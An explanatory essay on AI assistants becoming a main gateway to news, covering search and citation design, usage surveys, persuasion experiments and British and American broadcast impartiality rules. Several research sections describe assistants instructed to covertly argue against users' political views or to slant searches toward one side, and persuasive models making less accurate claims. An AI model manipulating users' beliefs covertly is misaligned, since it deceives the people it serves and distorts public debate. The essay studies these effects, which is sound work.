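# How an AI assistant should behave when it becomes the main gateway to news and information

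## What is a news gateway, and how far have AI assistants become one?

A news gateway is a service that people use to reach news produced by others, and that decides what they see first. Search engines and social media feeds are familiar examples. An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in conversation, often after searching the web. It runs on a language model, which is software that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known assistants. When someone asks one of them about the news, it searches, chooses sources and writes a single answer. Editors, search engines and feeds used to share this work.

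The rules that govern news developed around the old division. British broadcasters owe their audience due impartiality, which means treating different sides fairly, in a way that suits the subject. Search companies have faced years of argument over whether they may rank their own services first. Nobody has settled what an assistant owes its users, and the question would matter most if most of a population got its news through one. That is not yet the case, since in 2026 about 1% of people call a chatbot their main source of news. But products people use now already include the design choices that would matter then, and the easiest way to see them is to follow one question through such a product.

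### What happens to a question about the news

Suppose a user asks whether the new tariffs pushed up food prices. The question is mainly factual but politically charged, and last year's answer may now be wrong.

The assistant first decides whether to search. Anthropic leaves this to the model, which decides based on the user's request and can run several searches before it answers. Without a search, the answer depends on what the training text contained about tariffs, which may be many months old. Skipping the search treats the matter as settled background, like an editor who sees no need to send a reporter.

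When an assistant does search, it often doesn't use the user's own words. OpenAI says that ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and a later one "CHS-114 conference 2025". Rewording carries more political weight when the question is about tariffs, and the user may never learn which query the assistant sent. Searching for "tariffs food consumer price index" would probably lead to statistical agencies and economists, while "tariffs families grocery bills" would bring up more campaign material.

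The documents an AI assistant can retrieve depend on what someone else has indexed. For its business and university customers, OpenAI may send queries to Microsoft's Bing, with account details removed. When it does, Microsoft makes part of the editorial choice, even though the user is not dealing with Microsoft, and the assistant may never retrieve articles from a local paper that ranks badly on Bing.

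The assistant relies on some of the outlets it retrieves and ignores the rest. This source selection is the part of the process closest to an editor's job. An answer about food prices that rests on a statistics office and a news agency is a different piece of journalism from one that rests on a party website and a supermarket's press release. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compares the outlets that three models surfaced with those on Google News. It treats each system's pattern of choices as an editorial policy, whether or not the company wrote one down.

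The assistant then writes the answer. It chooses which finding to put first, whether to say tariffs "raised" prices or "contributed to" a rise, and whether to mention that economists disagree about the size of the effect. A traditional results page left most of these choices to the articles it linked to. The assistant can also introduce errors at this stage. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

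How an assistant cites its sources determines how visible the original reporting is. Anthropic keeps citations on for every web search, and each one includes the source page's URL. OpenAI offers a Sources button, warns that citations may be wrong or out of date, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. Readers learn more about where a claim comes from when the answer names the source, such as a statistics office, in its first sentence than when a logo appears below the answer.

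The remaining step, adapting to the user, can start as early as the search query. According to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*, ChatGPT can use stored details about a person when it rewrites their question as a query. OpenAI also infers a general location from the user's internet address and may share it with search providers. The same question could therefore lead to a search about soybean exports for a user recorded as a farmer, and about groceries for a parent on a tight budget. Little is known about how much this changes the news people receive. When Minici and colleagues added descriptions of an imaginary reader to their prompts (rich or poor, male or female, young or old, left or right), the main differences between the assistants and Google News remained. But their descriptions were a few words long, and a memory feature may draw on months of conversation.

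### Broadcaster, results page, feed, assistant

| Gateway | Who or what selects | What the user receives | Who else sees the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | Editors, often under a regulator | A finished programme in a fixed order | Everyone who tunes in |
| Search results page | Ranking software, after the user's query | A list of links with short extracts | Many of those who type the same words |
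| Social media feed | A recommender system (software that chooses and orders items for each user) and the accounts the user follows | A stream of separate posts | Nobody in that order, though others see the same posts |
| AI assistant | The model, its maker's instructions and its search providers | One written answer, usually with links | Usually nobody |

A broadcaster is a gateway only in a loose sense, since it makes much of the news it carries. It belongs in the comparison because it gives a single finished account, as an assistant does, and because anyone with a complaint can replay the programme. A classic search results page shows ten headlines from ten outlets, so readers can see that several versions exist and make the final choice themselves. A feed differs from person to person, but each post still carries its author's name. An assistant gives a single account, like a broadcaster,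 but gives it to each person separately, like a feed. Two neighbours who ask about tariffs therefore have no common programme to argue over or complain about.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that if everyone receives news tailored to their own interests and reading level, public debate loses the shared information it depends on. It also says that personalized answers can simplify and translate news, and can combine reporting from several outlets for people who would never have read them all. These claims are commentary, and no survey has yet measured either effect.

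People use assistants for news in some ways that older gateways don't support. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A search results page ranks newspapers but doesn't show readers an assessment of them.

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) finds that 42% of people who use AI chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original story, compared with 44% for search and 36% for social media. By their own account, most people who use chatbots or search for news do not regularly open the source. Among all respondents across 27 countries and territories, the figures are 4% for chatbots, 19% for search and 17% for social media. The Decoder concluded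 that almost nobody clicks, but the chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news.

Even the 42% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate in surveys how often they click through to sources. The share may well fall if people less interested in news start using assistants for it. Current users are unusually keen, with 38% in the Institute's most intensive group of news consumers, compared with 22% of everyone. A similar drop may already be under way in search. The analytics company Chartbeat found that visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. Many in the industry blame Google's AI summaries, but the totals alone can't separate their effect from other causes.

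### How many people use assistants for news

The widest comparison comes from the Digital News Report, an annual study by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The 2026 edition covers almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, roughly 2,000 in each. According to the Institute's *Methodology*, the polling company YouGov ran the survey online from mid-January to the end of February 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Panel members are not a random sample of the population, so the Institute gives no margin of error and disregards differences of two percentage points or less. Online panels also over-represent online habits. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the sample represents only younger English speakers. Because these four countries rank comparatively high on chatbot use and trust, the global average is probably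 a little too high.

Subject to those limits, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. It is 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest group. Only 1% of all respondents name AI as their main source of news. Weekly use doubled to 14% in South Korea and to 12% in Greece, but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain has the lowest figure, at 4%.

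A later US poll did find growth. In August 2026, 15% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, Haner reports. Another 65% never do, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Pew asked half a year after YouGov and did not ask about weekly use. Either difference could explain why only Pew found a rise.

Reliance on an AI assistant would worry people most during elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, ahead of the November 2026 midterms. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. In mid-October, only 8% of the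 5,273 adults Pew surveyed said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Pew's figure is probably the better guide to what people were doing, because AP-NORC's included people who only planned to use AI and covered AI in general.

From large collections of conversations, Minici and colleagues estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of all queries to AI assistants seek news. If that holds for ChatGPT, for which they cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day, even this small share would amount to roughly 30 to 125 million news requests daily.

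### What would make an assistant the main gateway

Even so, an AI assistant that serves as a whole population's main gateway to news is still hypothetical. Social media and video networks together are now the most widely used source of news, reaching 54% of people, but only 30% call them their main source. An assistant that most people relied on as their main source would be well above that 30%.

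AI assistants could become a news gateway by choice, if people open ChatGPT where they once opened a news app. Low trust is an obstacle. Only 20% of the Reuters Institute's respondents trust news from chatbots (44% among chatbot users), and people use chatbots more in countries where they trust them more. That link is much weaker for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else. Young people's habits make the shift more likely. Just over half of those aged 18 to 24 already get their news mainly from social media, video networks or chatbots taken together, and the Reuters Institute sees little reason to think they will adopt their parents' habits as they get older.

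AI assistants could become a news gateway sooner through search, because people wouldn't have to choose to use them. The Institute's 10% covers only standalone chatbots, not the AI-written summaries that now appear above ordinary search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 77% of American adults said they see such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. For now, Google doesn't show its summaries for many searches about breaking news and shows a row of published stories instead. If it lifted that restriction, a large part of the public would start to receive AI-written news without having decided to, and low trust might slow this no more than it has slowed social media. Voice assistants on phones and speakers could have a similar effect. Whether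 this would also change what people believe is a separate question.

### Curation, balance and transparency

The norms that might apply to an assistant in that position fall into three groups. The first, curation, covers which outlets and documents an answer draws on, and which stories come first when someone just asks for the news. It applies mainly to retrieval and source selection, and to the rewritten query that shapes both.

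Balance concerns how an answer treats questions on which people disagree. It does not require equal space for every position, and presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one is false balance. On the tariff question, a balanced answer would state plainly what the price data show and fairly describe the dispute over whether the tariffs are worth their cost.

Transparency covers what the assistant and the company behind it disclose. Some disclosures belong in the answer itself, such as where a claim comes from, how strong the evidence for it is, and whether stored facts about the user shaped the search. Others concern the whole system, such as which publishers have commercial agreements with the company and what instructions the model works under.

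An answer can satisfy one of these and fail another. It might cite every claim correctly but rely on three newspapers with the same owner, or draw on twenty outlets but present the government's case most persuasively. Disclosure will not necessarily fix the other two, since it helps only readers who can act on it. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of American adults from July and August, just 20% said it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

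## How much can a news gateway change what people believe?

The case for holding a country's main news gateway to stricter standards than a small news site rests on the claims that a gateway can change what people believe and that its size makes any slant more harmful. Experiments can test the first claim. The second depends partly on how many people the gateway reaches and partly on what happens to mistakes when everyone receives the same ones.

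### Agenda-setting, framing and persuasion

A gateway can influence people in three ways. Agenda-setting affects which subjects people consider important. If an assistant's morning summary leads with tariffs for a month, its users may come to believe that the election is about tariffs, even if none of them changes their mind about whether tariffs are a good idea. Framing affects which side of a subject people see. An answer can accurately describe the same tariff as a tax on groceries or as protection for steelworkers. Persuasion gives people reasons to accept a conclusion, for example that the government should repeal the tariff.

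A safeguard against one of these kinds of influence can miss the others. A rule against arguing for policies doesn't affect which stories an assistant puts first, and fact-checking won't catch one-sided framing if the facts are correct. Most experiments ask people for their opinion on a set question after they use a system, which measures persuasion and some framing but reveals little about agenda-setting.

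An assistant that only answers questions leaves the agenda largely to its users, but one that suggests subjects helps set it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found this almost by accident in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built an assistant and instructed it to bring up universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) with some users when a conversation allowed. After five weeks, only a third of those users had come across the subject. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of the app's daily digest and suggested conversation topics about the economy and money. Three weeks later the share had reached 60%, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 11 weeks longer. Users could still discuss whatever they liked, but many followed the suggestions.

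### Search rankings and social media feeds

The best-known evidence that a gateway can change how people vote comes from search-ranking experiments that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. They randomly assigned 4,556 people in the United States and India to search results that favoured one candidate or another. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, biased rankings shifted the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

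Those percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. They measure the relative growth in a candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters in 100 to 72 counts as a 44% shift. The 80% figure applied only to some demographic groups. Participants also answered straight after searching, when any effect would be strongest.

One follow-up, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested a design close to that of an AI assistant. It compared biased search results with and without a box above them that gave a single answer. Support for the favoured candidate grew by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people shown the box opened fewer results, 3.4 on average instead of 4.3.

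Feed experiments in real conditions point the other way. During the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics to change what consenting users saw. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months people saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Removing reshared posts cut the amount of political news people saw, and Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* reports no significant effect on attitudes there either. Nor did showing people less from sources that shared their politics, according to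 the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

These results are good evidence that feed ranking alone wasn't polarizing Americans in those months. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a slanted gateway, because nobody tilted the feeds towards a party. Americans had also formed firm opinions about Donald Trump and Joe Biden by then, whereas Epstein and Robertson deliberately studied undecided people.

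### Conversations meant to persuade

Conversation is the main difference between an assistant and a results page or a feed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments on its effects with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated it again. Their ratings moved 9.4 points more, on average, than those of people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they disagreed at the start. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

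Models persuaded people most when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, which also make up most of a news answer, but they were also less accurate when they did this. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, raters judged 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Conversation mattered more than tailoring, but a 200-word text by GPT-4.5 still had about two thirds of the effect of talking to it. A company could therefore influence a population without personal data, by giving everyone much the same answer.

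Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. In a study published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that change lasted a month (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). That is small compared with the British results but large for politics. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where fewer voters probably had a settled view.

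The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones also persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model that argued for the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized. An assistant could therefore affect turnout or protest even if opinion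 polls barely changed.

### Slant without open argument

The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew this. A news assistant is more likely to have slanted sources or wording than instructions to persuade, and the slant may be unintended. Fewer studies test this kind of slant, and most of them create it with hidden instructions, which makes it cruder than an accidental slant would be.

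The experiment closest to current products is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). Its 2,004 participants looked at mock search pages on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who read a summary ended up closer to its position than people who saw none, both in their attitudes and in the policies they supported. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The opinions of those who had the assistant also moved towards the slant of its suggestions.

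An older experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or neither. The topics were obscure, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and about 81% of opening messages just asked what the topic was. Opinions often moved with the slant, even among people from the opposing party. In a second task, participants divided a city budget, and Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. On topics that liberals tend to favour, even the model without a slant moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so an assistant can evidently influence opinion without anyone having chosen a side for it.

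The best test of slanted retrieval is a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. For about a week, whenever a participant brought up social media and mental health, their assistant either argued for the benefits or gave both sides. The researchers also instructed the one-sided version to word its web searches to find favourable evidence and to cite the sources that supported its case. They paid participants to discuss the subject.

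Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 7 in 100 people. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was too small to detect after nine. A change in one belief lasted longer than the rest, and after eight weeks people who had used the one-sided assistant were still less likely to say that scientists consider social media harmful. This may matter more for a news gateway than the change in attitude, since people often rely on their impression of what experts think when they meet a subject again.

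### Reasons to expect less in ordinary use

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the strongest reason for doubt. It involved 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had already used the assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view on basic income, adding a sentence or two when the conversation allowed it. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

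Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Hidden persuasion shifted support for a hypothetical ballot proposal for $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation, and the 1-point estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the topic.

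This is partly because people rarely discuss politics with AI assistants. Researchers pay people to do so in survey experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many would sustain such conversations by choice. Velez and colleagues report that in one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and politics or social issues of any kind in under 6%. But even among people who received the hidden arguments, views moved by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a long discussion.

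Suspicion of an AI also makes people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party, and it then persuaded them less. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion. Two of the slant experiments seem to contradict this. Fisher and colleagues found no benefit from recognizing the bias, and *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that in one of Epstein and Robertson's experiments, the 8.6% of people who noticed the skewed ranking shifted further than the rest. The warnings are better evidence because researchers assigned them at random,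 while people who notice bias on their own may differ from others in many ways.

The argument from rarity is much weaker for a main news gateway, because people go there to ask about public affairs. The hidden persuader in the main experiment had to work its subject into conversations about something else. A gateway would get questions about tariffs, immigration and the budget every day, so it would be more like the pilot, in which users raised the subject and the answer was slanted throughout.

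The fading in the pilot is also less reassuring than it looks, because it happened after the researchers removed the slant, and a gateway's slant might stay for years. Nobody has shown that the effect would keep growing. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports larger and larger shifts from repeated biased content, but in the field experiment, the people with the most openings for basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their views moved no further. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations, so the effect of daily exposure remains unknown.

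Velez and colleagues argue that users would stop using a manipulative assistant. Participants who used one said they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they sent about as many messages as other participants, though the researchers were paying them to hold conversations. Leaving would also be harder if the assistant were built into a phone or search engine.

A main gateway's slant would probably move opinion by a few points at most, and perhaps by much less than one, on familiar questions such as whom to elect president. It could move opinion considerably more on unfamiliar questions, such as a ballot measure few people have heard of.

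### A hypothetical calculation for 30 million voters

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that one assistant serves an entire electorate of 30 million voters, and that its slant leads a net 1 in 100 of those who use it for election information to switch from candidate A to candidate B. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because A loses one and B gains one.

| Users | Share using it for election information | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
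|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 100% | 300,000 | 600,000 votes |
| 30 million | 8% | 24,000 | 48,000 votes |
| 30,000 | 100% | 300 | 600 votes |

If all 30 million relied on it, the slant would overturn any lead of less than two percentage points. The second row uses the share of American adults who told Pew in October 2026 they were using chatbots for election information. At that level, the slant would change the result only of a very close race. The small service in the last row has the same effect on each user, but could hardly decide anything larger than a local election.

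An average shift of one point on a 0–100 opinion scale is different from a shift of one percentage point in votes. Everyone could have become very slightly warmer towards B without anyone changing their vote. How many votes change depends on how many people were close to changing their minds.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

The size of a gateway's audience matters for honest mistakes as well as deliberate slant. Imagine 20 news outlets with equal audiences, each of which estimates how much the tariffs raised food prices. Each is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the public's average belief will typically be wrong by only 2 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.45 points. If everyone relies on a single assistant that is just as error-prone, the average belief will typically be wrong by the full 2 points.

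Real outlets are not independent, since they copy one another and use the same news agencies. With $n$ outlets, a typical error of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two outlets' errors, the typical error of the average belief is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the 20 outlets reduce the error only to about 1.45 points. Adding outlets helps much less when they make the same mistakes, and this would also apply to using several AI assistants trained on similar text.

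Averaging helps the public as a group, for example in an election, where people misled in opposite directions can offset each other, but an individual reader may still believe a badly wrong figure. A single assistant could leave the public better informed if it were accurate enough, which in the example with independent outlets means a typical error below 0.45 points.

Disagreement between outlets also alerts people that someone must be wrong. A user who hears the same figure from friends, colleagues and the assistant sees little reason to check it, even if the friends got it from the assistant too. But once a company finds an error, it can correct it for millions of people at once. Outsiders may struggle to help find errors. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major providers can see little of how companies choose an assistant's settings or how often they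 change them.

### Does reach create a duty?

Some duties do not depend on reach. Even a chatbot with a hundred users should not invent facts or secretly argue against their political views, because that wrongs each person it deceives. Reach matters for choices that would be legitimate in a small outlet. A socialist magazine can fill its pages with stories about low pay, because its readers know its politics and other publications will answer it. If a country's main gateway selected stories in the same way, many people would never see a reply. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* similarly argues that when a large platform's algorithm favours a candidate, opponents cannot counteract it as they could a rival's advertisement.

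The duty therefore depends on both how many people use the assistant and how little else they consult. An assistant with 30 million users who also read newspapers and watch television has less power over their beliefs than one with 10 million users who do neither. One could object that this punishes a company for making a product people prefer, but choice is a weaker defence when the assistant is the default in a search engine or when users have no way of noticing what it left out.

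An AI assistant cannot have a duty to avoid all influence, since even accurate answers change minds, and often should. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one way to separate good influence from bad, by comparing how opinions change after a conversation with an AI model with how they change after a deliberative poll, in which citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their views. An assistant with more users should take more care over the direction of its influence. A company with 30 million users can reasonably be expected to test its answers for political slant before each update, even though the cost would put a service with 30,000 users out of business.

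## What do broadcasting rules on balance offer an AI assistant?

Governments have already had to decide what radio and television companies with very large audiences owe the public on disputed questions. Two well-documented standards are the American Fairness Doctrine, which lasted from 1949 to 1987, and British due impartiality, which is still in force. Both assume a licensed company that sends the same programme to everyone, so parts of them suit an AI assistant badly.

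### The Fairness Doctrine and scarce airwaves

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, set out the Fairness Doctrine in a 1949 report. Stations had to cover controversial issues that mattered to their community and offer "a reasonable opportunity for the presentation of contrasting viewpoints" (quoted in Hazlett, 1989, *The Fairness Doctrine and the First Amendment*). If nobody would sponsor the opposing view, the station had to air it at its own expense. A separate law gave election candidates equal time.

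In November 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station carried a 15-minute talk by the preacher Billy James Hargis, who said that the writer Fred Cook had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication and had written a book to smear the politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to let him answer. The station appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in the test case, *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

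The justices based their reasoning on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. If 100 people want licences and only 10 frequencies exist, the government must turn 90 of them away, and the 10 who get licences have no constitutional right to keep everyone else off the air. The justices therefore saw a licensee as a kind of trustee and put the rights of viewers and listeners before the licensee's own. Broadcasters warned that stations would drop controversial subjects to avoid giving away airtime. The Court called that speculative, but said it could reconsider if experience proved them right.

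Newspapers won the opposite result five years later. Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' organization and was running for the Florida legislature, demanded that the Miami Herald print his replies to two hostile editorials, as a 1913 Florida law entitled him to equal space. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). The justices described at length the argument that a few owners now controlled what Americans read and that new competitors could hardly afford to enter the market. They did not deny this, but held that the government cannot take over an editor's choice of what to print, even when a reply costs the paper nothing. They also took the fear of self-censorship more seriously than before, since editors who might have to print replies might decide that avoiding controversy was safest.

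### Did the doctrine silence stations?

In the 1980s the FCC questioned whether the fairness doctrine discouraged speech and whether it was still constitutional, and in 1987 it abolished the rule. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa (1997) describe the suspected deterrent as a tax on controversial speech. A station that broadcast an hour of heated argument might have to give its critics free airtime, while an hour of music created no such obligation.

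If the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from airing controversial topics, its repeal should have led to more talk programming. Informational programming on radio did grow sharply after the FCC loosened its content rules in 1981 and dropped the doctrine six years later. The timing supports the claim of a chilling effect but can't separate it from other changes in the same period. Music listeners were moving from AM to FM, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast, and satellites made it cheap to distribute one talk-show host nationwide.

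The growth in talk programming is also evidence about only the first duty, to cover public issues. It doesn't show whether listeners heard contrasting views, which was the aim of the second duty. Conservative hosts came to dominate American talk radio, so many listeners may have heard more about politics but from a narrower range of views.

Enforcing the Fairness Doctrine also caused problems. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes two cases in which officials of both parties abused it. Any rule that lets officials decide which coverage is unfair gives them a way to pressure critics.

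### What "due" means in due impartiality

British law states the duty more flexibly. The *Communications Act 2003* requires television and radio news to show due accuracy and due impartiality, and the regulator, Ofcom, sets detailed rules for this in its Broadcasting Code. The Code's section *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions* defines impartiality as not favouring one side, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme.

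Broadcasters need not give every view equal time or include every argument. According to guidance from Ofcom (2025), the right approach depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster signals the content in advance. The UK Parliament's *Broadcasting Act 1990* required an earlier regulator to make clear that the duty of impartiality does not demand "absolute neutrality on every issue" and leaves broadcasters free to uphold basic democratic values. For example, a newsreader need not be neutral about whether officials should count votes honestly.

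The Code asks for different things in different settings, and most of them resemble something people ask of an assistant.

| Setting | What the broadcaster must do | A similar request to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| News | Report accurately and impartially, normally without a politician as presenter | "What did Parliament decide today?" |
| Opinion programmes on political controversies | Make clear that the programme gives a personal view, and include other views in it or in the series | "Give me the best case for the tariffs" |
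| Major controversies and major current policies | Give due weight to a wide range of significant views, in each programme or in clearly linked and timely ones | "Are the tariffs worth it?" |
| Election periods | Give due weight to parties and candidates, and end discussion of election issues when polls open | "Who should I vote for?" |

Broadcasters and Ofcom don't always agree on the boundary between news and opinion. In February 2025 the High Court overturned Ofcom rulings against GB News, a right-leaning channel, for letting a politician present news items within a current-affairs show. An assistant can also move from news to opinion in the middle of a paragraph.

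Ofcom enforces the Code mainly through complaints. A viewer complains about a particular programme (to the BBC first, if the BBC made it), and Ofcom assesses the recording, which broadcasters must keep for a set period. If Ofcom sees a possible breach, it asks the broadcaster to respond and then publishes a decision with reasons. It can fine a broadcaster for a serious breach and, in extreme cases, revoke its licence. Ofcom must also weigh the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. As Baxter (2023) explains in a presentation of Ofcom's rules, that right is qualified, so the law may restrict it where necessary in a democratic society and in service of a legitimate aim.

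### False balance in the BBC's climate coverage

The BBC's climate coverage shows how a duty of impartiality can mislead an audience. Its programmes had repeatedly set climate scientists against people who rejected the finding that humans are warming the planet. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, its governing body at the time, and concluded that the BBC applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention.

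The problem continued after the review. In August 2017 Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, who wrongly said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The interviewer did not challenge the claim. The BBC later admitted the mistake, and in 2018 Ofcom found that the programme had broken its accuracy rules. That September the BBC's head of news told staff that impartiality did not require them to include outright deniers of climate change, any more than a sports report needs someone to dispute Saturday's football score.

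Lawson also had views on how much governments should spend on cutting emissions, and a programme could properly have set those against an opponent's. Due impartiality allows an interviewer to correct him plainly on the temperature record and challenge his policy views in the same interview. The tariff question also has factual and policy parts, and an answer often moves between them from one sentence to the next.

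This remedy for false balance depends on someone judging correctly which questions the evidence has settled. In 2020, many news outlets dismissed the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but intelligence agencies later treated it as an open question. An assistant that is the main gateway to news could mislead nearly everyone by treating a question as settled too early, whereas a small outlet would mislead only its own readers.

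### A programme with no plan B

A case that reached judgment on 4 December 2026 shows how hard the standard is to enforce, even against a single broadcast. In February 2024 GB News aired an hour-long programme in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints, according to Stanley (2026) in *A fine old mess*. Ofcom found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform" ahead of a general election, and fined the channel £100,000.

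GB News replied that it had planned a series with other party leaders, and that Labour put its own programme on hold after Ofcom announced the investigation. In the High Court's *GB News -v- OFCOM* (2026), Mrs Justice Collins Rice rejected this defence because the channel should have made other arrangements. "There was no plan B", she said, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). The ruling came almost three years after the broadcast, and long after the election at which balance would have mattered most. The channel is considering an appeal.

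Ofcom's critics mostly accuse it of doing too little. In *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, Mortimer (2026) reports that a former head of standards at the regulator wants a clampdown, and that ministers are considering what to do about MPs who present programmes. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026) reports that Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told a parliamentary committee that he encouraged two of the critics to set up a left-wing version of GB News.

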